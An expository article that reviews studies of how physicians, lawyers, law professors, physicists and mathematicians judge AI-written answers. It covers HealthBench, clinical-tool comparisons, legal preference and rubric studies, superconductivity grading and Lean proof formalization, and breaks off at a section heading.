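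Even so, the result is a warning for developers who pay physicians to rewrite a model's answers and then train on the rewrites. By HealthBench's measure, physicians' rewrites improved the answers in 2024 but not in 2025. Models have improved greatly since, so simply asking physicians to make an answer better is unlikely to work now. Physicians probably contribute more when they have a specific task, as the NASA scientists did once they had a checklist. The HealthBench rubrics are evidence that physicians know of gaps in a model's answers, but physicians showed that knowledge by writing a list of criteria for each conversation, and they may not draw on it when polishing a finished text.

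### Physicians' answers against models' answers

In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder test built around clinicians' work. Its tasks cover consultations about patients' care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and the rubrics, and other physicians reviewed them. About a third of the examples come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

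OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the tasks. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*, each worked within their own specialty, with unlimited time and access to the web. They were therefore domain experts, or at least close to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores:

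| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

Only one product had the 15-point lead. The physicians were close behind, level with or ahead of the other models. The chosen conversations were ones that models had failed on, which should, if anything, have hurt the models more than the physicians, so the physicians' position is harder to explain away.

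The physicians' score of 43.7 is low in absolute terms too. Specialists with unlimited time earned less than half of the points available on rubrics written by other physicians. Some of the shortfall must be real omissions, since physicians do forget things. Some is probably disagreement about what belongs in an answer, because a specialist writing three sentences to a colleague may leave out background that earns points on a rubric, although the scoring also penalizes length. The score alone can't show how much each contributes.

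One check suggests that the criteria are mostly sound. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared all 1,135 with clinical guidelines, setting aside 150 on non-medical matters such as formatting. Guidelines directly supported 881 (89%) of the remaining 985 and contradicted 28. They did not cover another 67, and for nine they stated that evidence or consensus was lacking. A language model did most of the matching and the researchers then inspected its work, so they allow for some error and claim 86% support. This partly answers GAPS's objection that rubrics lack a basis in evidence, although it concerns the newer test. It also does not assess the weights, and a criterion can agree with a guideline but matter little to the person asking.

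OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes the next comparison, which did not use rubrics. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote replies to representative health conversations. A separate panel of physicians compared these replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. The panel judged each reply's accuracy, communication and completeness, how well it followed instructions, and how much it helped with a health decision.

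The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free ChatGPT users receive, above the physicians and older models on every criterion. It also found fewer specific failures in the model's replies than in the physicians', which more often missed warning signs or a needed referral, failed to ask for missing context, or ignored local conditions of care.

This evidence is stronger than the HealthBench scores in one respect, because physicians gave the verdicts themselves instead of an automated grader. It is unclear how much style influenced them. Even with the source hidden, the panel might have guessed it, since models write in a recognisable way and the Hannover evaluators nearly always spotted the chatbot. The Hannover evaluators preferred the physicians' answers. Either the newer replies are good enough to overcome a distrust of AI, or this panel distrusted AI less.

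OpenAI built HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and the June comparison, as well as the models that came out ahead. Its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, and the company turns their feedback into the rubrics it uses to measure progress. A model developed to satisfy these physicians should do well on a test of what they want. That is a reasonable way to build a product, but it leaves open whether physicians elsewhere want the same things. OpenAI has published the HealthBench data, so others can at least examine the questions and criteria.

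OpenAI also reports that doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations before its launch and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Doctors objected to the remaining responses, about 28. The 99.6% figure shows how rarely doctors noticed a problem, but nobody planted known errors to measure how many they would miss.

### Two studies with opposite winners

In two studies from the summer of 2026, physicians judged the same kinds of AI tool, but the results conflicted. Both studies included OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature and is free to verified clinicians in the United States.

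Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, published the first in *Nature Medicine* in June. They compared OpenEvidence and the subscription tool UpToDate Expert AI with three general-purpose models. The first test used 500 questions from MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second used 500 prompts from HealthBench, and a panel of three language models judged whether the answers met the criteria.

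For the third, the researchers took 100 queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's own private version of GPT during routine work. Twelve US physicians, who did not know which system had written which answer, marked the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three physicians marked each answer. Google's AI Overview joined this part as a free alternative. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, report the results:

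| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

Only the last column contains physicians' judgments. All 12 physicians individually ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but they agreed much less on single answers. The journal's published *Peer Review File* gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, although the physicians' marks were within one point of each other 89–95% of the time. The graders at Hannover also agreed more readily on the ranking than on individual replies.

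*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result. The study used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. The judges were 149 practising physicians, matched to questions in their own specialties. For each question, a physician compared two unlabelled answers on five measures, choosing the better one or "about equal" on each. The general models were newer versions than in the first study, except for Gemini.

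The researchers reported a win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A system that won 45% of its comparisons, lost 20% and tied the rest would score +25. In the main analysis, physicians saw only the text of the answers, without citations:

| Measure | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
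| Clinical utility | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |

The studies differ most obviously in where their questions came from. In each, physicians had originally put the questions to the kind of system that won. A test made up of the questions physicians usually ask one tool will suit that tool, and clinicians may use OpenEvidence for a quick evidence search but a general model for an awkward case. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, describes doing this.

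That can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14.1 on accuracy and by more on the other measures. In the *Nature Medicine* study, on questions from the same source, it scored at least 14 points below every general model. The questions were alike, but the *Nature Medicine* study had language models count how many criteria an answer met, while Feng and colleagues had specialists choose the answer they thought better. Feng and colleagues prefer their method because a rubric fixes in advance what makes an answer good.

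The two studies also measured different qualities. The *Nature Medicine* physicians graded clarity, where OpenEvidence came last with a mean of 2.84. If its overall mark is a plain average of the four qualities, the other three averaged about 3.37, still below the general models' overall marks but closer to them. The *Nature Medicine* study concluded that the tool's weakness was communication, not knowledge. Feng and colleagues did not measure clarity but asked about sources and verifiability, which OpenEvidence offers its users. The *Nature Medicine* study did not assess citations. The findings on completeness conflict more directly. Physicians in the *Nature Medicine* study often noted that OpenEvidence's answers were incomplete, whereas those in Feng and colleagues' study rated them the most complete of the four.

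The *Nature Medicine* team collected its answers to the real queries through a web browser in February, and Feng and colleagues collected theirs through a programming interface in June. The tool may have changed between those dates.

OpenEvidence's role in the second study is another reason for caution. The company helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, and the questions came from its own platform. None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) finished the survey. About half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts. On accuracy, account holders preferred OpenEvidence's answers by +33.8 and physicians without accounts preferred them by +22.6, so familiarity probably explains part of the lead but not most of it.

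Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes three of OpenEvidence's objections to the *Nature Medicine* study. The company argued that general models had already seen the MedQA and HealthBench questions, with answers, during training. It said that HealthBench rewards arbitrary choices of style, and gave an example in which OpenEvidence scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. It also pointed out that the researchers had added the real queries only after peer reviewers criticised the other two tests.

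The first objection is a serious one for the two public tests. One reviewer raised it before publication, and also pointed out that OpenAI had created HealthBench and that, in the first draft, the only grader was an OpenAI model and another OpenAI model ranked first. The researchers replaced the single grader with three models from different companies and added the physicians' evaluation, which they now call their primary evidence. Adding it late does not make it weaker. The 100 queries had never been public, so training on them can't explain the third result. The complaint about style is plausible for some criteria, and *Position* classed 13% of those in HealthBench Professional as non-medical, but it doesn't apply to physicians who gave marks directly.

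OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its relevant interests under institutional and journal policies. UpToDate instead criticized the sample as small and impossible to reproduce, and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, which lets others check them. But their study also lacks a reference standard, and both studies rely on physicians' opinions instead.

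An earlier test, NOHARM, gives the specialised tools a little support. Another reviewer noted that a specialised medical model beat the best general one on it by a very narrow margin. Together, these results give a hospital little reason to rely on a published ranking. Its own specialists could compare the tools on questions its staff ask, which would remove the largest differences between the two studies.

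### What a physician's verdict can show

A physician reading an answer can identify wrong statements, missing information and unsafe advice. The *Nature Medicine* study gives some idea of what physicians find. Raters could add a note to their marks, and the researchers sorted 101 notes on low-scoring answers into types of error, allowing several types per note.

| Type of error | Notes, all six systems |
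|---|---|
| Incomplete clinical content | 55 |
| Omission critical to safety | 33 |
| Factual error | 20 |
| Disorganised or hard to follow | 18 |
| Wrong for the audience, or too wordy | 16 |
| Did not answer the question | 7 |
| Invented or unsupported claim | 4 |

In their notes, the physicians reported missing material far more often than false statements, which fits NOHARM's finding that omissions made up most of the severe errors. OpenEvidence had 12 of the 33 safety-critical omissions. Yet the six systems did not differ significantly when the same physicians had to flag outright harmful content or hallucinations. The note counts are rough because writing a note was optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

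Accuracy ratings also depend on how much the rater checks. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two long answers and give five ratings. Few could have looked up a trial or a dose in that time, so their accuracy ratings mostly reflect whether a specialist found an answer believable. These ratings are useful because specialists notice claims that clash with what they know, but specialists could easily miss a well-phrased error in an unfamiliar detail.

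Agreement between these physicians was modest. Two physicians who judged the same pair gave ratings within one step of each other on the five-point scale 74–77% of the time, compared with 52% expected from random ratings. Weighted kappa for verifiability was only 0.09. Most physicians had to judge verifiability and source quality without seeing any citations.

Physicians' grades do not show whether patients fare better. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) summarises trials and physician-graded studies in which models matched or beat clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, and cautions that they do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Most used written case histories, where someone has already decided which facts to include and nobody has to persuade a worried patient to take the advice.

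Research on how AI replies affect patients has mostly relied on ratings too. In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) found ten studies published by March 2025, none of which was a randomised trial. In one, raters judged 45.1% of a chatbot's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' replies. Another came closer to measuring an effect on patients. Their comprehension of their pathology reports rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10 when GPT-4 had simplified the text. No study in the review directly assessed long-term trust.

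Clinicians can also keep good advice from reaching the patient. Kucharski describes an analysis of almost 1,500 real encounters in Kenyan primary-care clinics using an AI tool. The tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, so a physician grading them on paper would have passed nearly all. But clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their documentation, and when they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than beneficial ones.

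## Lawyers and law professors as judges

Physicians can check many of the criteria they write against clinical guidelines, but lawyers often have nothing similar to consult. They can check whether a statute exists, but much of their work consists of arguing for a conclusion that another competent lawyer would reject. In one question, written for a 2026 study of contract law, an aunt promises her nephew a monthly stipend if he quits his part-time job to study. Courts generally enforce a promise only if something, called consideration, is given in exchange for it. One professor could answer that the nephew gave up his job because his aunt asked him to, so she has to pay. Another could answer that she offered a gift, and that quitting was only the condition for receiving it. Both could be good answers if the professors apply the rule carefully and admit where it is vague.

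Court results are a poor measure of a brief's quality. A strong brief can lose because the client's facts are bad (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *JudgmentBench*), and a weak one can win because the law clearly favours that side.

In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) propose that experts judge legal answers by a shared professional standard of careful legal reasoning. Nobody has written this standard down in full, but if professors who judge separately keep choosing the same answers, they are probably applying the same one.

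### Sixteen professors and 40 questions

Salinas and colleagues invited all 60 professors who had recently taught contracts from a particular casebook, and 16 took part. The professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers selected 40: ten about cases or statutes, ten about legal doctrines, ten hypotheticals, and ten policy questions. The hypotheticals were about how the law applies to invented facts, such as whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway. The policy questions were about the reasons behind a rule.

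Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM drew on the casebook. The researchers told both systems to keep to the length of a typical professor's answer, usually 50 to 108 words. The professors then compared pairs of unlabelled answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie and never judged their own answers. They made 2,918 comparisons, some between the two AI systems.

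The AI systems won about 75% of their comparisons with professors. All 16 judges chose the AI answers more often than their colleagues' answers, and the judge least favourable to AI chose them 56% of the time. The lead was about the same for every type of question, with Gemini's win rate ranging from 74% on hypotheticals to 77% on cases and statutes. NotebookLM had access to the casebook but won only 40% of its comparisons with Gemini.

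Judges could also flag an answer as poor enough to harm a student's learning. The average share of judges who flagged an answer was 3.53% for the AI answers and 12.06% for the professors' answers. The paper gives no agreement rate for the flags, and some may reflect one professor's strong opinion. Averages for individual professors ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, so at least one professor had a lower average than either AI system.

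### A shared standard or a shared liking for AI answers

The professors could have favoured the AI answers because those answers met a common standard more often, or because the professors shared a liking for the way AI systems write and otherwise followed their own tastes. To test this, Salinas and colleagues took comparisons between Gemini and a professor that at least two judges had seen, and calculated how often two judges made the same choice. They compared this with the lowest agreement possible given Gemini's win rate p, which is |1 − 2p|. Agreement was generally well above this minimum, so they concluded that the judges shared a standard.

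However, agreement can never fall below this minimum, and even random votes will often exceed it. Suppose four professors judge the same two answers and split two against two. Two of the six pairs of professors agree, so the measured agreement is 33%. That is above the minimum of zero, even though the professors are as divided as possible.

A fairer baseline is the agreement that independent votes would produce. If every judge chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time regardless of its content, two judges would agree about 63% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). Using Gemini's win rates on the different types of question keeps this figure between 62% and 65%.

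| Type of question | Agreement between judges | Questions labelled as having no clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 77% | 6 of 10 |
| Case or statute | 68% | 0 of 10 |
| Hypothetical | 65% | 2 of 10 |
| Doctrine | 65% | 2 of 10 |

(The professors who wrote the questions supplied the labels. The last column counts questions that turned on a vague standard or lacked a clear rule or precedent.)

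Agreement was well above the baseline only on the policy questions. These were also the only type in which most questions had no clear answer, which fits the idea that professors share a standard even without an answer key. On the other three types, a shared preference for Gemini would account for nearly all the agreement. Perhaps both answers to those questions were usually correct, so the judges chose by taste.

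The results for individual professors are better evidence of a shared standard. The 16 professors' win rates against the AI systems ran from 3% to 51%, whereas they should have been about equal if the judges had merely liked AI prose. Salinas and colleagues also scored each professor's answers using only the other judges' votes, and found that a judge was more likely to prefer a professor's answer to the AI's when the other judges had rated it highly. The judges evidently recognised some of the same qualities, although their agreement alone doesn't show that these were legal qualities. Length and other features of style accounted for only part of the AI systems' lead.

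The most capable professors might have noticed flaws in answers that satisfied everyone else. To test this, the researchers measured each judge's skill by how often that judge's own answers won. Judges whose answers did well were no harder to please, but with 16 judges, only a strong trend could have been detected. Writing a good answer in three minutes is also a different skill from finding a mistake in someone else's.

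### What an office-hours test leaves out

Professors were asked to spend no more than three minutes on each answer, avoid research, and respond as they would in office hours or after class. This made the test realistic, but it means the AI systems beat answers written in a hurry. A professor with an hour and a library might have done much better, but the study didn't test this. The judging was also quick. In trial runs, a comparison took about 45 seconds after some practice, which is enough time to recognise a familiar doctrine but not to look up a case.

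The professors labelled 24 of the study's 40 questions, including eight of the ten hypotheticals, as having one clear answer or a narrow set of compatible ones. Julian Nyarko, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that "these weren't just simple questions with obvious answers", and a question with a clear answer can still be hard for a student. But the law itself was unsettled on only ten questions, so the study is a limited test of how experts judge two defensible conclusions.

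The judges came disproportionately from the 14 highest-ranked law schools, whose professors made up 38% of participants but 22% of those invited. The judges also appear to be co-authors of the paper, which lists 16 professors from 14 schools alongside the Stanford team. The researchers did not ask them to guess which answers came from AI, so it is unclear how well the blinding worked.

The main limitation of the study by Salinas and colleagues is that it did not measure what students learned. A professor may prefer an answer because it is complete and precise, while a confused first-year student may gain more from a partial answer that prompts another question. The researchers say their results do not show better student outcomes, and they recommend randomised trials within courses. They also did not test longer exchanges, in which a tutor has to find out what the student has misunderstood.

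The two AI systems were among the strongest available in August 2025. The researchers later used an LLM judge to rank newer systems, and it again ranked every AI system above the professors.

### Rubrics and preferences from one pool of attorneys

The professors gave only preferences, so the study can't show whether a rubric would have captured their standard better. Yang and colleagues, a team that also includes Nyarko, compared preferences with rubrics on longer legal work. They used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private test by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks included drafting counterarguments to a summary judgment brief and rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task.

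The judges were 51 practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience, who could skip tasks outside their expertise. For each task, an attorney either scored answers against a rubric or chose between two answers, then switched to the other method for the next task. The same pool of attorneys therefore graded the same tasks by both methods, but no attorney graded the same task both ways. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

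To compare the methods, the researchers needed a ranking of answers that didn't depend on either one. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

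| | Rubric | Pairwise preference |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which pooled grades put "good" above "intermediate" | 60% | 93% |
| Tasks on which pooled grades put "excellent" above "good" | 53% | 83% |
| Tasks on which pooled grades put "excellent" above "intermediate" | 57% | 97% |
| Single comparisons that matched the intended order | 54% | 67% |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

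Guessing would give 50% in the first four rows. By this measure, preferences were far more reliable than rubrics and took less than half the time. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for preferences and 0.15 for rubrics.

Much of the strength of the preferences came from pooling the attorneys' choices. A single attorney chose the intended better answer only two times in three, but if 15 attorneys chose independently at that rate, the majority would be right about nine times in ten. Pooling did little for the rubric scores, because a higher-level answer and a lower-level answer earned the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

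However, the answer intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. A program that always chose the longer answer would therefore have outscored every group of attorneys in the study.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking 12 of the attorneys to return. They kept each "excellent" answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer. Across 300 comparisons, the "excellent" answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers split the original advantage into a part due to length, L, and a remainder, Q:

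before the reversal: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
after the reversal: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving the two equations gives about 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. The calculation assumes that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. It also can't separate a bias towards long answers from a sensible preference for fuller analysis, since a longer rewrite may contain more useful law.

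This weakens the case against the rubrics. A prompt that asks for "good" instead of "excellent" work may produce a shorter memo that covers nearly all the same essential points. If so, the tied scores were accurate, and the attorneys who compared whole answers were partly rewarding length. The rubrics may instead have missed real differences in judgment and nuance, as Yang and colleagues suggest, and their data fit either explanation.

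The results by experience are hard to interpret for the same reason. Attorneys with four to seven years in practice chose the answer intended to be better 74% of the time, compared with only 56% for those with 20 years or more. Senior lawyers may be worse judges of AI work, or they may be harder to impress with a longer memo. Only seven attorneys were in the most experienced group, so the difference may also reflect the choices of a few individuals.

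The study can't show whether attorneys agreed with one another more when scoring answers with a rubric or when choosing between them. The researchers had generated 50 versions of each answer, so two attorneys rarely saw the same one. Rubric scores from different attorneys overlapped 206 times, with a moderate reliability of 0.44, while preferences overlapped only three times. When two attorneys compared the same two levels on the same task, they favoured the same level 55.3% of the time. Independent judges who each picked the higher level 66.9% of the time would agree 55.7% of the time, so the attorneys agreed no more than their shared tendency to pick the higher level would predict. They might have agreed more if they had read identical texts.

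Unlike preferences, rubrics record which points an answer missed. Preferences may be a quicker way to choose between two tools, but a law firm that wants to know why a tool's memos are weak will still need a rubric.

### How closely lawyers' scores match

In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts marked the same 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10. The average correlation between their marks was 0.70, so they broadly agreed on which answers were stronger. But their marks differed by 1.95 points on average, so they could still disagree about whether a middling answer should pass.

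Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task with a structured rubric. In *LP-Eval* (2026), two legal experts assessed AI-written legal propositions, which are short statements of the law drawn from court decisions. They reached 0.94 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that can stay high when graders give nearly everything the same mark, so the figure is not directly comparable with the kappas in other studies. A language model, GPT-OSS, agreed with the experts almost as well, at 0.91 and 0.93. But only the experts found significant differences between propositions from well-established cases and those from recent ones.

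Some studies cannot measure agreement between graders. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), seven members of a law faculty each graded the AI answers in one subject of the written exam. If the answers in a subject scored badly, the model may have been weak in it or the grader may have been strict.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public procurement. The exam committee found many weaknesses in the law and logic of their answers. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, overlooked most of these and gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument, even though it had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a reader without legal training could easily make the same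 mistake with a fluent answer.

### Legal advice in front of the public

*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) is an early study of how people without legal training respond to legal advice from ChatGPT-4o and from lawyers. Its participants were 288 adults living in the UK, recruited online. The researchers wrote 18 requests for advice about traffic, planning and property law, based on questions posted on Reddit. ChatGPT-4o answered each one, and so did one of three lawyers with expertise in the relevant field.

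In the first experiment, 100 people rated how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice, from 1 to 9. Half knew whether a lawyer or a language model had written it. Those who didn't know rated the model's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. Those who knew rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. In a second experiment, 78 new participants who didn't know the source also rated the model's advice higher, at 7.08 to 6.82. In a third, 110 people tried to identify the source and did better than chance. The differences in confidence were modest, and both kinds of advice scored high.

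The participants rated their willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was right, and one example shows why that matters. A homeowner said the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited two planning acts and advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that restrictions on its material or colour apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas and listed buildings. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. A reader would miss the problem unless they knew the planning rules or thought to look them up.

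The law professors also preferred AI answers, but neither study gave the same answers to both groups, so the results don't show that experts and the public judge legal answers alike. The professors read answers from newer models and chose what to give a student, while the public rated advice on different questions for their own use. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) draws on earlier research that asked members of the public and legal professionals from elite law schools identical questions, and reports that most language models responded more like the public. But the earlier research compared people's own views on legal questions and did not ask them to grade AI answers. Schneiders and colleagues have published all 18 requests with both sets of advice, so other researchers could ask lawyers to grade exactly what the public read.

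## Scientists and mathematicians as judges

Lawyers often disagree because the law allows more than one defensible conclusion. Scientists who study an unsolved problem disagree because nobody yet knows how to reconcile experiments that seem to conflict, so a specialist's judgment is the best check available. In mathematics, a person or a computer program can check a proof step by step. Computers now do much of that checking, but the smaller job left to mathematicians still takes expertise.

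### Twelve specialists and an unsolved problem

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance. In 1986, physicists discovered that certain ceramics containing copper and oxygen, now called cuprates, superconduct at unusually high temperatures. Physicists still can't explain how, and four decades of experiments on many cuprates have produced results that seem to contradict one another.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how well six AI systems knew the superconductivity literature. A panel of 12 specialists wrote 67 questions and the answers they expected. Some questions had widely accepted answers, and others involved conflicting measurements or rival theories. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2026. In *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*, Venugopalan and Kim (2026)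 present it as a test of whether language models can become expert-level research partners.

ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro searched the web. The other two systems, Google's NotebookLM and one the researchers built, worked from a fixed library of 1,726 experimental papers, which they compiled mainly from the references in 15 review articles that specialists recommended.

Specialists graded each answer as bad (0), ok (1) or good (2) on several criteria, without knowing which system had written it. Nine of them graded the answers on the first four criteria below, each covering some of the questions, and two graded the images.

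| Criterion | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Balanced perspective | Presents the competing views where specialists disagree |
| Factual comprehensiveness | Leaves out no known experimental facts |
| Succinctness | Explains briefly and clearly, without repetition |
| Support by evidence | Cites trustworthy experiments, and cites them fully |
| Relevance of images | Shows experimental figures that bear on the question |

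None of these criteria is a simple test of correctness. When a field has not settled a question, a grader can only judge whether an answer represents the evidence fairly and completely, so the grader must know the evidence.

NotebookLM scored higher than all four web-searching systems on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence, and slightly higher on succinctness. The researchers' own system scored lower than NotebookLM on text but higher on images than Perplexity, the only other system that supplied them consistently. Guo and colleagues conclude that answers improve when a model works from vetted literature.

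The library may not be the only reason NotebookLM did better. The researchers also told it to write for a reader with a PhD in physics and to summarise the major points of view, which is almost exactly what the first criterion rewards. Many of the researchers work at Google, which makes NotebookLM, but the blind grading limits any bias, and NotebookLM also beat Google's Gemini.

### What the specialists noticed

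The systems did well on questions with a definite numerical answer. For instance, the specialists asked how many charge carriers one cuprate must contain before its electrons reorganise in a particular way, and all six systems gave a satisfactory figure. A general reader could probably have checked that figure by looking it up.

The answers about conflicting evidence had faults that are much harder for non-specialists to see. One question was about the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, a change of phase that would happen at absolute zero. The panel expected ten lines of evidence. NotebookLM gave four tidy bullet points, with materials and numbers, and even the best answers covered only a small part of the panel's list. The library included papers on some of the missing experiments, but those papers never mention quantum critical points. The specialists knew the experiments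 were relevant anyway, but a general reader who searched for the phrase would presumably have missed the papers too.

Another answer cited early evidence that electrons in one group of cuprates pair up in a pattern called s-wave, but it left out later papers, also in the library, that had revised that view. A reader who checked the citation would have found a genuine paper that supported the claim. Only someone who knew the later work, or looked for it, would have realised that the claim was out of date.

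The specialists also found speculative theories presented as accepted consensus, and reasonable answers that cited papers about unrelated materials. They wanted answers about the size of the vortices in these superconductors to include a particular microscope image, which shows a disturbance about 10 nanometres across around each vortex. Neither of the systems that could display images found it.

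Guo and colleagues warn that the systems' authoritative tone can make subtle inaccuracies misleading to non-experts. The kinds of error make this plausible, but the study had no non-expert graders, so we can't tell how many of the faults non-experts would have caught. The scores also measure how well the answers satisfied one panel, which recommended the reviews behind the library, wrote the questions and graded the answers. In a field with rival theories, another dozen specialists might have expected different points.

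The answers were written in December 2024 by systems that are long out of date. The researchers acknowledged this when they released the study, and noted that some panel members had already seen newer models handle text better. Updating the results would require the same small group of specialists to grade everything again.

### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas, and they leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. A grader has to decide whether each missing step can be filled in. Competition problems, like those the undergraduates judged in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, have short solutions, but a research proof may run to hundreds of pages and reach a conclusion that nobody has established before.

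The classification of finite simple groups shows how much specialists can overlook in a very long proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them all. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, totalling roughly 15,000 pages.

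In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a version of the Enormous Theorem's proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The work exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and dropped hypotheses (conditions a theorem needs). Axiom describes another 34 as noteworthy deviations from the published record, or about one for every 440 pages.

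The most substantial of the 34 concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proved it another way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

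Specialists probably missed some of the smaller errors because they knew the subject well. A reader who has used a condition for years may fill it in without noticing that the text leaves it out. This does little harm among colleagues, but it makes specialists less reliable at checking what the text proves.

The Unbalanced Group Theorem also shows that believing a theorem and accepting its proof are separate judgments. The theorem was true, but any mathematician who accepted the flawed argument for it had made a false acceptance. When people grade proofs to train a model, passing a bad proof because its conclusion is true rewards the model for bad reasoning.

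Models now write proofs faster than specialists can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of the papers that had no Lean code. Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm a wrong sign once someone points to it, but finding it requires reading every line carefully. Three is a minimum for the number of flawed papers among the roughly 400 without Lean code, because others may have errors that nobody has found.

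Mathematicians can also use Lean on their own work before anyone else reads it. Taylor (2026) describes doing this in *Lean for the working mathematician* and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow.

### What Lean leaves to the expert

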